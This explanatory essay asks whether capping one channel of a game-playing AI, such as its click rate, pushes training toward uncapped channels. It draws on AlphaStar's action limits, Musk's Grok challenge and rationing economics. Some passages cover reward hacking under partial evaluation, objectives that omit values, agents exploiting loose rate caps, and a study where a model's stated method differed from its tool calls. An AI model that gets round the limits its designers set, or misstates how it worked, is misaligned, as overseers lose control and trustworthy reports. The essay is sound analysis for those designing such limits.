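# Limiting one channel of an optimising agent: substitution, separate caps and joint budgets

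## What does it mean to limit one channel of an agent?

Developers sometimes hold AI systems that play games or operate computers to human limits. They slow the system's reactions, restrict how often it may click, or show it only what a person at the same screen could see. Each limit covers one measurable quantity, and a system that keeps learning under the limit may gain more from the unrestricted quantities.

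Elon Musk proposed a public test with such limits on 25 November 2025. He wrote on X that Grok 5, a language model his company xAI was developing, should try to beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. In this online game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). Each player controls one character, a "champion". *TLoL*, a developer's web page about building AI players for the game, reproduces Musk's two conditions. Grok has to watch the monitor through a camera that picks up no more detail than normal human eyesight (20/20 vision), and its "reaction latency and click rate" may not beat a human's.

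The post does not specify which human it means. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human capabilities, which would be a much stricter limit than a professional's speed.

The proposal limits what the model sees, how soon it reacts and how often it clicks, but leaves much else unlimited. Precision is the easiest omission to miss. *TLoL* treats the second condition as a guard against bots with better reactions and better mechanical precision than people, but a limit on click rate only counts clicks. An agent could click as seldom as a professional, land every click on the exact pixel it needs, and still be within the rules. Memory is also unlimited. A person remembers roughly where an opponent was last seen and when that opponent's strongest ability will be ready again, while a program could keep an exact record for all five opponents. Nor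 does the proposal limit planning, which here means how many possible continuations the model works through between one click and the next.

It is less clear whether practice is limited. Musk added, as quoted by Ngo, that Grok 5 could play "any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting", and Sheep Esports reported this as a further condition, that Grok 5 would have no training base specific to the game. Even that condition would not limit the amount of experimenting, which can be very large. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the professional team OG at the similar game Dota 2 in 2019, ran at its peak on 172,800 CPUs and 1,536 GPUs at once, according to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025).

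The two conditions also don't limit coordination. Five human players have to tell each other what they see and intend. *TLoL* assumes that Grok would control all five champions, and TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* guesses that five computers with five cameras would feed one model. Under either arrangement, the five champions could act on shared information without having to send each other messages.

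TweakTown reported that the South Korean team T1, the reigning world champions, accepted within days, and that Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, replied "Let's discuss". By early December 2026, there were no reports that the match had taken place. In October 2026 Musk said that a related project, Tesla's screen-watching software, was learning League of Legends, but he shared no video or scores, according to BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk*. *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes a three-hour live stream on 1 December in which Groktimus, a descendant of that software, played the action game Diablo IV with human teammates.

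Groktimus works under some of the proposed conditions. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026) that it takes in streaming video of the screen, puts out mouse and keyboard commands, and has no access to the game's memory or internal interfaces. A small, fast network turns the last five seconds of video into commands, while a larger Grok model handles tactics and character development. QbitAI concludes that the system has exactly the information bandwidth of a human player. That is true, at most, of the information it receives from the screen. The article mentions no limit on how fast Groktimus reacts or clicks, and a limit on what it remembers or plans would be separate from both.

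### Policies, channels and caps

Here, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and puts out actions. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each possible action $a$ given $h$, everything the agent has observed so far.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial. The agent plays, the designer's program scores the result with a number, the reward (say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which tended to precede high rewards become more probable. Over many games this pushes up the expected total reward,

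$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the game. An *optimising agent* is one whose policy comes out of a process like this. The program need not want anything. The pressure comes from the training, which reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that the designer never thought of.

A *channel* is one measurable source of an agent's advantage: what it sees, how soon it reacts, how often and how precisely it acts, what it remembers, or how far it plans. A *cap* is an upper limit on one channel, and it is *binding* if the agent would otherwise exceed it.

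Many caps have no effect on the agent they apply to. In November 2025 the developer Surya Dantuluri told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to play League of Legends. Dantuluri reported, in a post that *TLoL* quotes, that the model clicked around the game fairly effectively but was too slow to win. Capping that agent at human reaction time would have changed nothing, but the same cap might well constrain a system built around a fast network, such as Groktimus.

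To enforce a cap, a designer usually puts a layer of software between the agent and the game. Everything the agent sees and does passes through the layer, which can interfere in a few simple ways:

- It can delay. With a delay of $d$ steps, the agent at time $t$ receives the observation from time $t-d$, so that it cannot respond to an event any sooner than that.
- It can block. The layer counts the agent's recent actions and, once the count reaches the permitted number $K$ within a window of $W$ seconds, discards further actions until older ones drop out of the window.
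- It can hide. The layer removes whatever lies outside the part of the map that a player's screen would show, or passes on only the pixels. Musk's camera would do this job with hardware.

The effect of a rate cap depends on the time window over which it is measured. Suppose the cap is 300 actions in any 60 seconds. An agent could take all 300 in a five-second fight and then sit still for 55 seconds. It would satisfy the cap while acting at 3,600 actions per minute during the fight. A shorter window prevents this, but it also forbids the short bursts that people produce.

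Whoever runs the contest also has to control the layer, because an audience cannot check it by watching. The Groktimus stream showed the keys and mouse movements live, but sceptics cited by 量子位 pointed out that this proved only that some input had reached the game, whether from the model, a script or a person.

The designer must also decide when the layer goes in. A *frozen agent* meets the new limit with its old policy: training is over, and the layer simply gets in its way. A *retrained agent* has gone through optimisation under the limit, so its policy has had a chance to adapt. The two can behave very differently under the same cap. A frozen agent that loses half its actions will probably just play worse, because no process is looking for a better use of the other half. (It can still adapt a little, if its policy already contains responses to being slow or half-blind.)

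### Why anyone wants human-like limits

Players give fairness as the reason for such limits. After OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0, OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, complained about a machine "being able to out-reflex you over and over" (reprinted by Sheep Esports). People who lose to faster reflexes tend to feel that the match wasn't the kind of contest they had entered.

Researchers object too, because an agent that wins by dodging every attack gives poor evidence that it understands the game. *TLoL* compares this way of winning to a hydraulic press. Świechowski and Ślęzak write that AI players in strategy games often reason less well about strategy than people do, and make up for it by watching the whole map and directing many units at once. A win rate reflects both abilities, so removing the superhuman one should make it a better measure of the ability the researcher wanted to test. Their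 comparison of finished agents with people is consistent with substitution but doesn't test it, because it doesn't involve capping one channel and observing the others.

Other designers want an agent that can stand in for a human practice opponent, teacher or teammate. An agent that acts on things no person could have noticed is a poor substitute, however well it plays. Świechowski and Ślęzak list signs from earlier studies that a player is a bot, including pixel-perfect aim and, in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, collecting items without looking at them. They also warn that without such precise calculation, bots often become too weak to be believable.

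These purposes have different requirements. A fair match only requires an agent to stay below certain limits, however far below. A stand-in has to resemble people, who are also slow, forgetful and sometimes aimless. A cap can hold an agent's reaction speed down to a human level, but it cannot produce a human pattern of hesitation. In a tactical war game, a neural network that Świechowski and Ślęzak trained on play data told humans from bots with an F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.92 out of 1. An earlier method that used only numerical features scored 0.58. A bot's play can therefore contain many signs that it is a bot, and removing the most obvious one may leave the rest.

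### StarCraft II and the counting of actions

Some of the best-documented caps come from StarCraft II, a strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned to play it under limits on its action rate. In the standard contest, two players act at the same time. Each starts with a base and some workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, though the loser usually resigns first.

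Players divide the work into two kinds. "Macro" is managing the economy by keeping workers busy, spending resources promptly, expanding to new bases and choosing what to build. "Micro" is controlling individual units, especially in battle, where pulling a wounded unit out of range at the right moment saves it. Both require actions, and a person who spends ten seconds on a fight is not running the economy in that time.

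The camera makes this worse because the screen shows only a small part of the map in detail, with a miniature of the whole map in one corner. A player has to move the view to manage a base or a battle somewhere else. The "fog of war" also hides areas that no friendly unit can see. An agent that reads the positions of all visible units directly doesn't have to move a camera, but the fog still hides those areas from it.

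Speed is usually measured in *actions per minute*, or APM, but programs count it in different ways. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, an encyclopedia page on the older StarCraft: Brood War, describes several of these programs. One of them, BWChart, counts selecting units, giving orders and training troops but ignores clicks on the miniature map, and it splits the total into micro and macro. Programs that analyse recorded games average over the whole match, while most live counters use intervals of about sixty seconds, so the same play can produce quite different numbers.

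Many of the actions counted in a human player's APM do nothing. Players repeat an order to the same spot, or select a group of units and give it no command. *Effective actions per minute*, or EPM (Liquipedia writes eAPM), leaves out these repeated or empty commands. The filter is debatable because, as Liquipedia notes, repeating an order makes sense on a lagging connection, where the first one might get lost. The difference between the two counts still matters when an agent's cap is based on human APM. Suppose a player has 300 APM, of which 200 are effective. An agent capped at 300 APM can make all 300 actions effective, which gives it 50% more effective actions than the player whose speed set the cap.

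Training would tend to find that margin, since an agent that wastes actions under a cap loses games. This shift is *substitution*, a rise in the use or refinement of one channel because a designer has capped another. The claim to be tested is that when a designer puts a binding cap on one channel and keeps training the agent, the agent comes to draw more of its advantage from the uncapped channels. A drop in performance after the cap neither supports nor refutes this claim, so an experimenter has to measure the other channels before and after retraining. If the agent has become weaker but uses those channels just as it did before, that result counts against the claim.

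## Why would a cap on one channel shift effort to the others, and when would it not?

A cap can push an agent towards its uncapped channels, leave them alone, or make the agent use them less. The outcome depends on how the channels combine, and an example with two channels can produce all three. Let an agent's performance be

$$U = 12a + 12p - a^2 - p^2 - s\,a\,p,$$

where $a$ is its action rate and $p$ is how far it plans, both in arbitrary units. More of either helps at first. The squared terms make each further unit worth less than the last, and eventually harmful. The final term links the two channels, and the number $s$ sets the direction and strength of the link.

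A small increase in planning changes performance at a rate of $12 - 2p - sa$. Training that works perfectly raises $p$ for as long as this rate is positive and stops when it reaches zero, so

$$p = \frac{12 - s\,a}{2}.$$

The same reasoning for action gives $a = (12 - sp)/2$. With $s = 1$, both equations hold at $a = p = 4$, where $U = 48$.

Now suppose a designer caps $a$ at 2. A frozen agent still plans at 4, and its performance drops to 44. The cap has raised the rate of gain from extra planning from zero to 2, so retraining increases $p$ to 5, which is substitution, and performance recovers to 45. Loosening the cap a little would now add performance at a rate of $12 - 2 \cdot 2 - 5 = 3$ per unit of action, which is the cap's *shadow price*.

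Two channels are *substitutes* if having less of one makes the other more valuable. In StarCraft II, for example, an agent that positions its army well before a fight needs fewer rapid clicks to rescue units during it, so limiting its click rate makes planning ahead more valuable.

When $s = 0$, the channels are independent. Without a cap, the optimum is 6 for both action and planning, and planning stays at 6 wherever the designer caps action.

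With $s = -1$, the channels are *complements*: having less of one makes the other less valuable. The optimum is $a = p = 12$, and capping $a$ at 6 lowers the optimal $p$ to 9. A plan to attack in three places at once is useless to an agent too slow to command three armies, so an agent retrained under the cap would make fewer such plans.

Capping one channel therefore drives an agent into the others exactly when $s$ is positive. Optimisation alone doesn't guarantee a positive $s$, because the agent optimises equally hard in all three cases.

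A rise in a channel's share of performance can easily be mistaken for substitution, which requires a change in the channel itself. When $s = 0$, capping action at 3 lowers its contribution to performance from 36 to 27, while planning still contributes 36. Planning's share rises from 50% to 57%, though the agent plans exactly as it did before.

### What links the channels

In a real agent, $s$ has several sources, including the task's payoffs, as in the StarCraft examples, and run-time cost, when two channels use the same processor or compete for time. Economists often define substitutes and complements by cost alone. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises their usage by calling tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost.

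Payoffs and costs can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that planning and acting help each other in the game, with a payoff of $12a + 12p + ap$, but that the agent pays for both out of one pool, at a cost of $(a+p)^2$. Subtracting the cost from the payoff gives

$$12a + 12p + ap - (a+p)^2 = 12a + 12p - a^2 - p^2 - ap,$$

which is the original formula with $s = 1$. The two channels are complements in the game and substitutes for the agent. Someone who knew the game very well could still guess the sign wrong.

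In many game-playing agents, a cap frees little computation at run time, because a neural network of fixed size does roughly the same amount of calculation at every step. The cap would then have to shift effort to other channels through training, where both the number of adjustable parameters and the number of games are limited. If a cap makes split-second unit control useless, training could reuse the parameters that handled it for something else, such as tracking the opponent's economy. This shift would be less likely in a network with spare capacity.

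If using a channel has no downside for the agent, the agent already uses it fully, so capping another channel cannot increase its use. In the example, take $s = 1$, drop the $-p^2$ term so that planning has no diminishing returns, and let the hardware limit $p$ to 4. The optimum is still $a = p = 4$. When the designer caps $a$ at 2, the marginal value of planning rises from 8 to 10, but the agent cannot plan more because $p$ is already at its limit.

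Capping an agent's action rate often doesn't enlarge its memory, because a network with a fixed-size memory carries all of it from step to step at any action rate. Training under the cap can still change what the memory holds. For example, the time at which the opponent's next attack is due might replace the exact health of each unit in a fight. An experimenter who measured only the memory's size would miss this change.

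### What economists found about rationing

Wartime governments rationed certain goods, and economists asked how this affected purchases of other goods. The standard answer goes back to Tobin and Houthakker's *The Effects of Rationing on Demand Elasticities* (1950). According to Latham's *Quantity Constrained Demand Functions* (1980), they conjectured that a smaller ration of one good raises consumption of its unrationed substitutes ($s = 1$) and lowers demand for its unrationed complements ($s = -1$). Latham also showed that the conjecture can fail in disequilibrium, when markets don't clear.

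Deaton and Muellbauer (1981) point out in *Functional Forms for Labor Supply and Commodity Demands* that the original method describes behaviour only near the point where the ration just begins to bind. A cap that halves an AI agent's action rate is far from that point, so the method does not reliably describe how the agent would respond.

Neary and Roberts, in *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*, extended the theory to tighter rations using a virtual price, which is the price at which an unrationed household would freely choose the amount that the ration allows. In the example, if the cap were replaced by a penalty of 3 points of performance per unit of action, equal to the shadow price, the agent would still choose $a = 2$ and $p = 5$. In this simple setting, a penalty of the right size and a hard cap lead the agent to the same choice.

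In *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, Podkaminer (1984) objected that Neary and Roberts treat a ration as an amount the household must consume, whereas a real ration is an upper limit. He also constructed cases in which the virtual prices are not unique or no positive ones exist.

The first objection applies to an agent under several caps, because the designer has to find out which of them bind. When $s = -1$, a cap of 10 on planning binds on its own, since the agent would otherwise plan at 12. If the designer also caps action at 6, the agent would plan at only 9, so the planning cap no longer binds.

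Rationing also has an effect that doesn't depend on whether goods are substitutes. A household that can't buy all the butter it wants will spend the leftover money on something else. *The Comparative Statics of Quantity Constraints and Conditional Demands* (Whitney and Mackay, 1980) separates the total effect of a quantity limit into a substitution effect and an income effect of this kind.

An agent has an income effect only if its channels share a fixed pool, because otherwise a cap on one channel frees nothing for the agent to use on the others. Suppose $s = 0$, so the task doesn't link acting and planning, and the agent divides 8 units of processor time between them. Without a cap, it gives 4 units to each. If acting is capped at 2, planning rises to 6.

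How much a limit on one good changes spending on others seems to depend on which good is limited. *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing* (2014), which studied British households as wartime controls were ending, found that food rationing affected spending across unrationed goods, while rationing of other services had little effect. This is evidence that limits can redirect the behaviour of people with budgets, and it is consistent with substitution in trained agents but doesn't test for it.

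### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists reached a related result from the side of rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The school pays a bonus $\alpha_1$ per unit of measured basic skills. The best bonus for the school is

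$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much a little more of each kind of teaching is worth to the school. $C$ is the teacher's private cost of effort. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how fast each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task. The denominator reduces the bonus if the teacher dislikes risk ($r$) and the test is noisy ($\sigma_1^2$).

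The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ in the numerator is the amount of higher-order teaching that one more unit of basic skills displaces. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the school should pay a smaller bonus because the bonus draws effort away from teaching the school also values. If it is negative, the tasks are complements and the school should pay a larger bonus. The corresponding ratio in the two-channel example is $s/2$, which is why removing two units of action added one unit of planning.

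A cap pushes effort away from the capped channel, unlike a bonus, which pulls effort towards the measured task. The nearest thing to a cap in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is a ban. They note that an office can forbid personal phone calls more easily than it can limit them to 2% of working hours, and write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives".

In their model of such bans, all the time an employee would have spent on the forbidden activity goes to the employer's task rather than to the remaining personal activities. This follows from assuming that each further hour on the employer's task is worth as much as the last, and that the employee's cost depends only on total hours. The freed effort goes wherever the next hour is worth most. By the same logic, a cap on clicks might improve an agent's aim without changing its planning or memory.

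In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI training. Their agent divides a fixed effort budget among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designer would want, and generally puts in less.

Suppose the designer values two dimensions equally, and quality in each grows as the square root of effort. Suppose also that the evaluation scores only one of them, with the same weight the designer gives it, and that the agent's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on the designer's real aims. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into the scored dimension and 20% into the other, instead of half into each.

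Wang and Huang's result depends heavily on the fixed budget. They also concede that the distortion weakens when effort on an evaluated dimension also improves an unevaluated one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence. They ran no experiment, but they propose giving the same model more and more tools to see whether quality falls on the unevaluated dimensions.

### Objectives that leave something out

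*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result about omissions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Because of a constraint, past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot optimises an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions, the person ends up worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

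Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement will push both to about 7.1 and leave the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

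The theorem supports part of the claim that caps backfire, but doesn't prove it. On that claim, if a designer wants an agent that is human-like in speed, precision, memory and planning but limits only its speed, training will sacrifice human-likeness in the other three. The theorem does support the conclusion that if superhuman precision wins games and no rule forbids it, training will tend to produce it.

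But the theorem also applies before the designer caps anything. Even then, the objective left out human-like precision, and training had already sacrificed it as far as doing so helped the agent win. The theorem explains why an uncapped channel may end up far outside the human range, but it doesn't imply that capping speed pushes precision further out. To predict whether it will, the designer still needs to know the sign of $s$.

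Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute that its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain for the person. They admit that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective as the robot works. For a designer of caps, that would mean measuring the agent again after each round of training and limiting any channel that effort has shifted to.

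*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed objective defined only by outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, and that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids this and produces valuable results. This is a reason to limit agents, but it gives little support for limiting a single channel, because a cap on one channel reduces capability only to the extent that the other channels don't make up for it. In the example, the cap takes 4 points from the frozen agent and 3 from the retrained one.

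### What would count as evidence

None of these theorems gives the sign of $s$ for a particular agent in a particular game, so it has to be measured. The basic comparison is between a frozen agent and a retrained agent under the same cap. The frozen agent shows the effect of the cap alone, and the difference between the two shows the effect of retraining under the cap.

In economics, the Le Chatelier principle holds that a response to a change is larger in the long run than in the short run. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, prove it under weak assumptions about the cost of adjusting. Adjusting less must never cost more than adjusting further in the same direction, and the choices must be complements in a broad sense.

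Two substitutes, such as acting and planning, also satisfy the second condition if we measure how little the agent acts, because it plans more as it acts less. This suggests that the uncapped channel should move further the longer retraining lasts. Reversing one measure in this way no longer works when three or more channels are all substitutes for one another, and an uncapped channel can then even shrink. For instance, a cap on clicks might increase planning, and better planning might reduce the need for memory.

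The comparison needs a third agent as a control, trained for as long as the retrained agent but without the cap. The retrained agent has had more training than the frozen one, so its planning might have improved even without the cap. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different agents.

A single cap shows very little about the shape of the response, so the experimenter should also sweep the cap, which means repeating the comparison at several levels from loose to tight. DeepMind varied AlphaStar's action limit in this way. In the example with $s = 1$, a sweep gives these values:

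| Cap on $a$ | Planning after retraining | $U$, retrained | $U$, frozen | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 47.25 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 44 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 41.25 | 39 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 32 | 6 |

The cap has no effect until it binds. After that, planning rises by half a unit for each unit of action the cap removes. This linear response follows from the simple formula. Deaton and Muellbauer show that, for households, a proportional response is always a fair approximation when the ration is close to what people would have chosen, but it holds for large cuts only under special preferences. A real agent's response might level off or reverse under a tight cap, and an experiment that tests only one cap level could easily miss that.

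We can't tell from the score alone whether a cap shifts effort to planning, even across a whole sweep. With $s = 1$ and a cap of 2, the frozen agent loses 4 points and retraining recovers 1. With $s = -1$ and a cap of 6, the frozen agent loses 36 points and retraining recovers 9. Retraining recovers exactly a quarter of the loss in both cases, although planning rises in the first and falls in the second.

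One way to examine an uncapped channel is to disable it and measure how far the agent's score falls. In the example with $s = 1$, removing all planning lowers the uncapped agent's score by 16 points, the frozen agent's score under the cap by 24, and the retrained agent's by 25. Of the 9-point increase in dependence on planning, 8 points appear as soon as the cap is applied, and only the 1 point added by retraining reflects substitution. The right comparison for measuring substitution is therefore again between the frozen and the retrained agent.

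Direct measurement is better where possible, because watching the agent's visible output may not be enough. An experimenter can record how far each click lands from its target, how long after an event the agent still acts on it, and how many moves ahead a planning program searches.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a study of whether AI systems follow instructions about how to do a task, gives an example from language models. A model can write that it will read each file individually, then either do so or fetch all the files in one batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which it had done, but a log of the model's tool calls shows the difference. The study tested what observers can detect, not what happens when one channel is capped and the model is retrained.

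Direct measurement is also more sensitive. After retraining, the capped agent in the example plans 25% more but scores only about 2% higher. An experimenter who recorded only wins and losses could easily mistake that 2% for noise.

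## What did limiting AlphaStar's action rate do?

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave AlphaStar fairly loose action limits in its first matches against professionals and much tighter ones in the version it published in October 2019. It also trained a series of agents under limits ranging from zero actions to no limit. For that series, DeepMind reported only how well each agent played, not how it played.

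### The first matches

AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded games between people, then improved by reinforcement learning against other versions of itself. In December 2018 it played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind revealed the results on 24 January 2019. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three "races", which have different units and buildings. MaNa specialised in Protoss, while TLO normally played Zerg.

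AlphaStar had to satisfy several limits at once, and any action beyond them had no effect:

| Window | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

DeepMind wanted to model both the average speed of professionals and their short bursts of speed, according to Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft. But spectators saw AlphaStar reach 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute (APM), far faster than they had seen any person play.

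The limits allowed this because none of them covered less than five seconds. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, calculates that a program can act once per step of the game, or 1,344 times a minute. At that rate AlphaStar could have used up its five-second allowance of 50 actions in a little over two seconds. The game's counter also counts some of the agent's actions more than once, which raises the displayed rate further.

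DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives a mean of 277 actions per minute for the agent, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose key settings inflated his count. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not a "superior click-rate". It based this partly on internal tests in which a version that had to move a camera became almost as strong as one that didn't. That comparison isn't evidence about click rate, because it varied how the agents saw the map, not how often they could act. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

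### Fast in fights, slow elsewhere

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the released replays, which list each player's commands. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower by two measures. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds came to 495 APM, against MaNa's 615.

The commands behind the peaks were very different, though. MaNa reached his early in the game, when little was happening, by repeatedly switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won it the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them close together, shot the most vulnerable enemies first, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and used a few actions for production at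 its own base.

Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their fastest five-second stretches often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but mostly peaked between 200 and 350 in combat. Some combat peaks were higher, but these tended to include repeated clicks or orders to train new units, and Korzekwa could not confidently credit anyone with more than 400 to 450 APM of actual fighting. As far as Korzekwa could find, one professional won a game without exceeding 215 APM in combat.

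Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and on six it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. Korzekwa judged by eye which stretches were combat, and used a tool that could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the windows are five seconds long. The difference between AlphaStar and the professionals is probably too large for these errors to explain.

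Korzekwa suggests that AlphaStar saved much of its allowance for the critical moment. If so, it shifted its actions within the capped channel, taking the same number at better times. A cap on the number of actions encourages this because an action in a decisive battle counts the same as one in a quiet base. AlphaStar could also control its pace, since it chose with each action how long to wait before the next.

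It is much less clear that the limits caused the saving. Unused actions expired after a minute at most, so AlphaStar couldn't build up a reserve for a battle late in the game. The one-minute limit was also fairly loose. An agent could spread 160 actions over a thirty-second fight and still have taken 140 in the thirty seconds before it, a rate of 280 APM. AlphaStar's average of 180 was far below that. (DeepMind's average of 277 for all the games is closer to the limit, but DeepMind seems to have counted differently, since its average for MaNa is also much higher than Korzekwa's.)

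An agent with no limit would probably also act fastest in fights, where speed helps most. Korzekwa had no uncapped AlphaStar to compare with, so the replays are consistent with AlphaStar saving actions for fights because of the cap, but they don't show that the cap caused the faster play in fights.

### The argument over spam clicks

A count of actions also ignores how much each one achieves. Korzekwa describes a ten-second burst in which Serral, then a top player, took 100 actions, about a third of them by holding down a key. AlphaStar's combat bursts contained no such padding. The agent also never misclicked, because it specified units directly instead of aiming a mouse at them.

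The cap can't have caused AlphaStar's accuracy, because the interface provided that accuracy at any action rate and training under a cap could not increase it. Training could improve which orders the agent gave and what proportion of them did anything useful.

The blogger Aleksi Pietikäinen, quoted by the news site Boing Boing, argued that AlphaStar was so fast because of its "inability to unlearn the human players tendency to spam click". Spam clicks are repeated or empty commands, a habit AlphaStar would have picked up from human games. Under a strict limit, these clicks would have left too few actions for the agent to learn to fight, so DeepMind would have had to raise the limit. In an important battle, the agent could then use the larger allowance for useful commands.

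On Pietikäinen's account, imitation kept AlphaStar from adapting to a cap in the most obvious way, by no longer wasting actions. He called this "pure speculation". A commenter on Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* complained that he could have tested it on the released replays but didn't.

A click that does nothing gives no advantage, so the more AlphaStar spammed, the less its high APM helped it. Pietikäinen's argument therefore works only if the agent spammed during training but stopped in the fights that mattered. That could be true, since DeepMind's researchers said their agents often repeated move orders needlessly, and Korzekwa saw no spam in the fastest combat. But DeepMind could also have tried to remove the habit directly, for instance by filtering empty clicks out of the human games or giving the agent a tiny penalty for each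 click.

DeepMind's researchers also said that early agents trained under very low action limits did no micro (control of individual units) at all. Spam might have used up the allowance, as Pietikäinen supposed. But an agent that didn't spam would also do no micro if it had only a few actions and gained more by using them on its economy.

### The tighter limit of October 2019

Irpan expected tighter limits to change AlphaStar's strategy. In the first matches it relied heavily on Stalkers, early units that can learn to teleport short distances. In the fourth game against MaNa, it controlled three groups of Stalkers at once to destroy his Immortals, a type of unit that normally beats Stalkers. Irpan wrote that if AlphaStar depended too heavily on this control, tighter limits "should force AlphaStar to learn something new". One suggested change was to limit actions over a window as short as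 one second.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the next version. It played all three races, had to move a camera, and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It reached the Grandmaster league with each race and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

The new limit reduced the number of actions allowed per minute by only 12%, from 300 to 264, but reduced the number allowed in five seconds by 56%, from 50 to 22. DeepMind therefore mostly restricted bursts, which people had complained about.

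DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains that one agent action can consist of selecting units, giving an order and choosing its target. The game's counter may register this as up to three actions. Moving the camera also used up one of the 22 actions, although the game doesn't count it, so an agent that moved the camera more had fewer actions left for orders.

This helps to explain how AlphaStar's measured speed could go well above 264. Vinyals and colleagues give these figures for EPM, the rate of effective actions, as the game reports it:

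| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average action rate is 3% to 13% above the human average, depending on race, while its 99.9th percentile is 27% to 48% below the human one. But some of the human peaks are inflated. A rate of 4,166 EPM would be 69 actions a second, which is more decisions than anyone can make. Zerg players can produce many units by holding down one key, and the game apparently counts at least some of the repeats as effective.

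The agent's bursts in combat seem to have gone as well. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had met the new AlphaStar online and found peaks of about 380 APM, which occurred outside fights. TLO, a co-author of the paper who advised DeepMind on the limits, said the agent's control was excellent and precise but no longer felt superhuman. A short-window limit should have this effect, but the comparison isn't controlled, because DeepMind had also added the camera, changed the training opponents and extended the training from 14 days to 44.

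Liu calculated how many of each side's actions were effective in the Protoss agent's published games. AlphaStar averaged 200 APM, of which 182 (91%) were effective. Its opponents averaged 247, of which 154 (62%) were effective. At one moment in one game, the human player was acting at 461 APM, of which only 48 were effective, while all of AlphaStar's 221 were effective.

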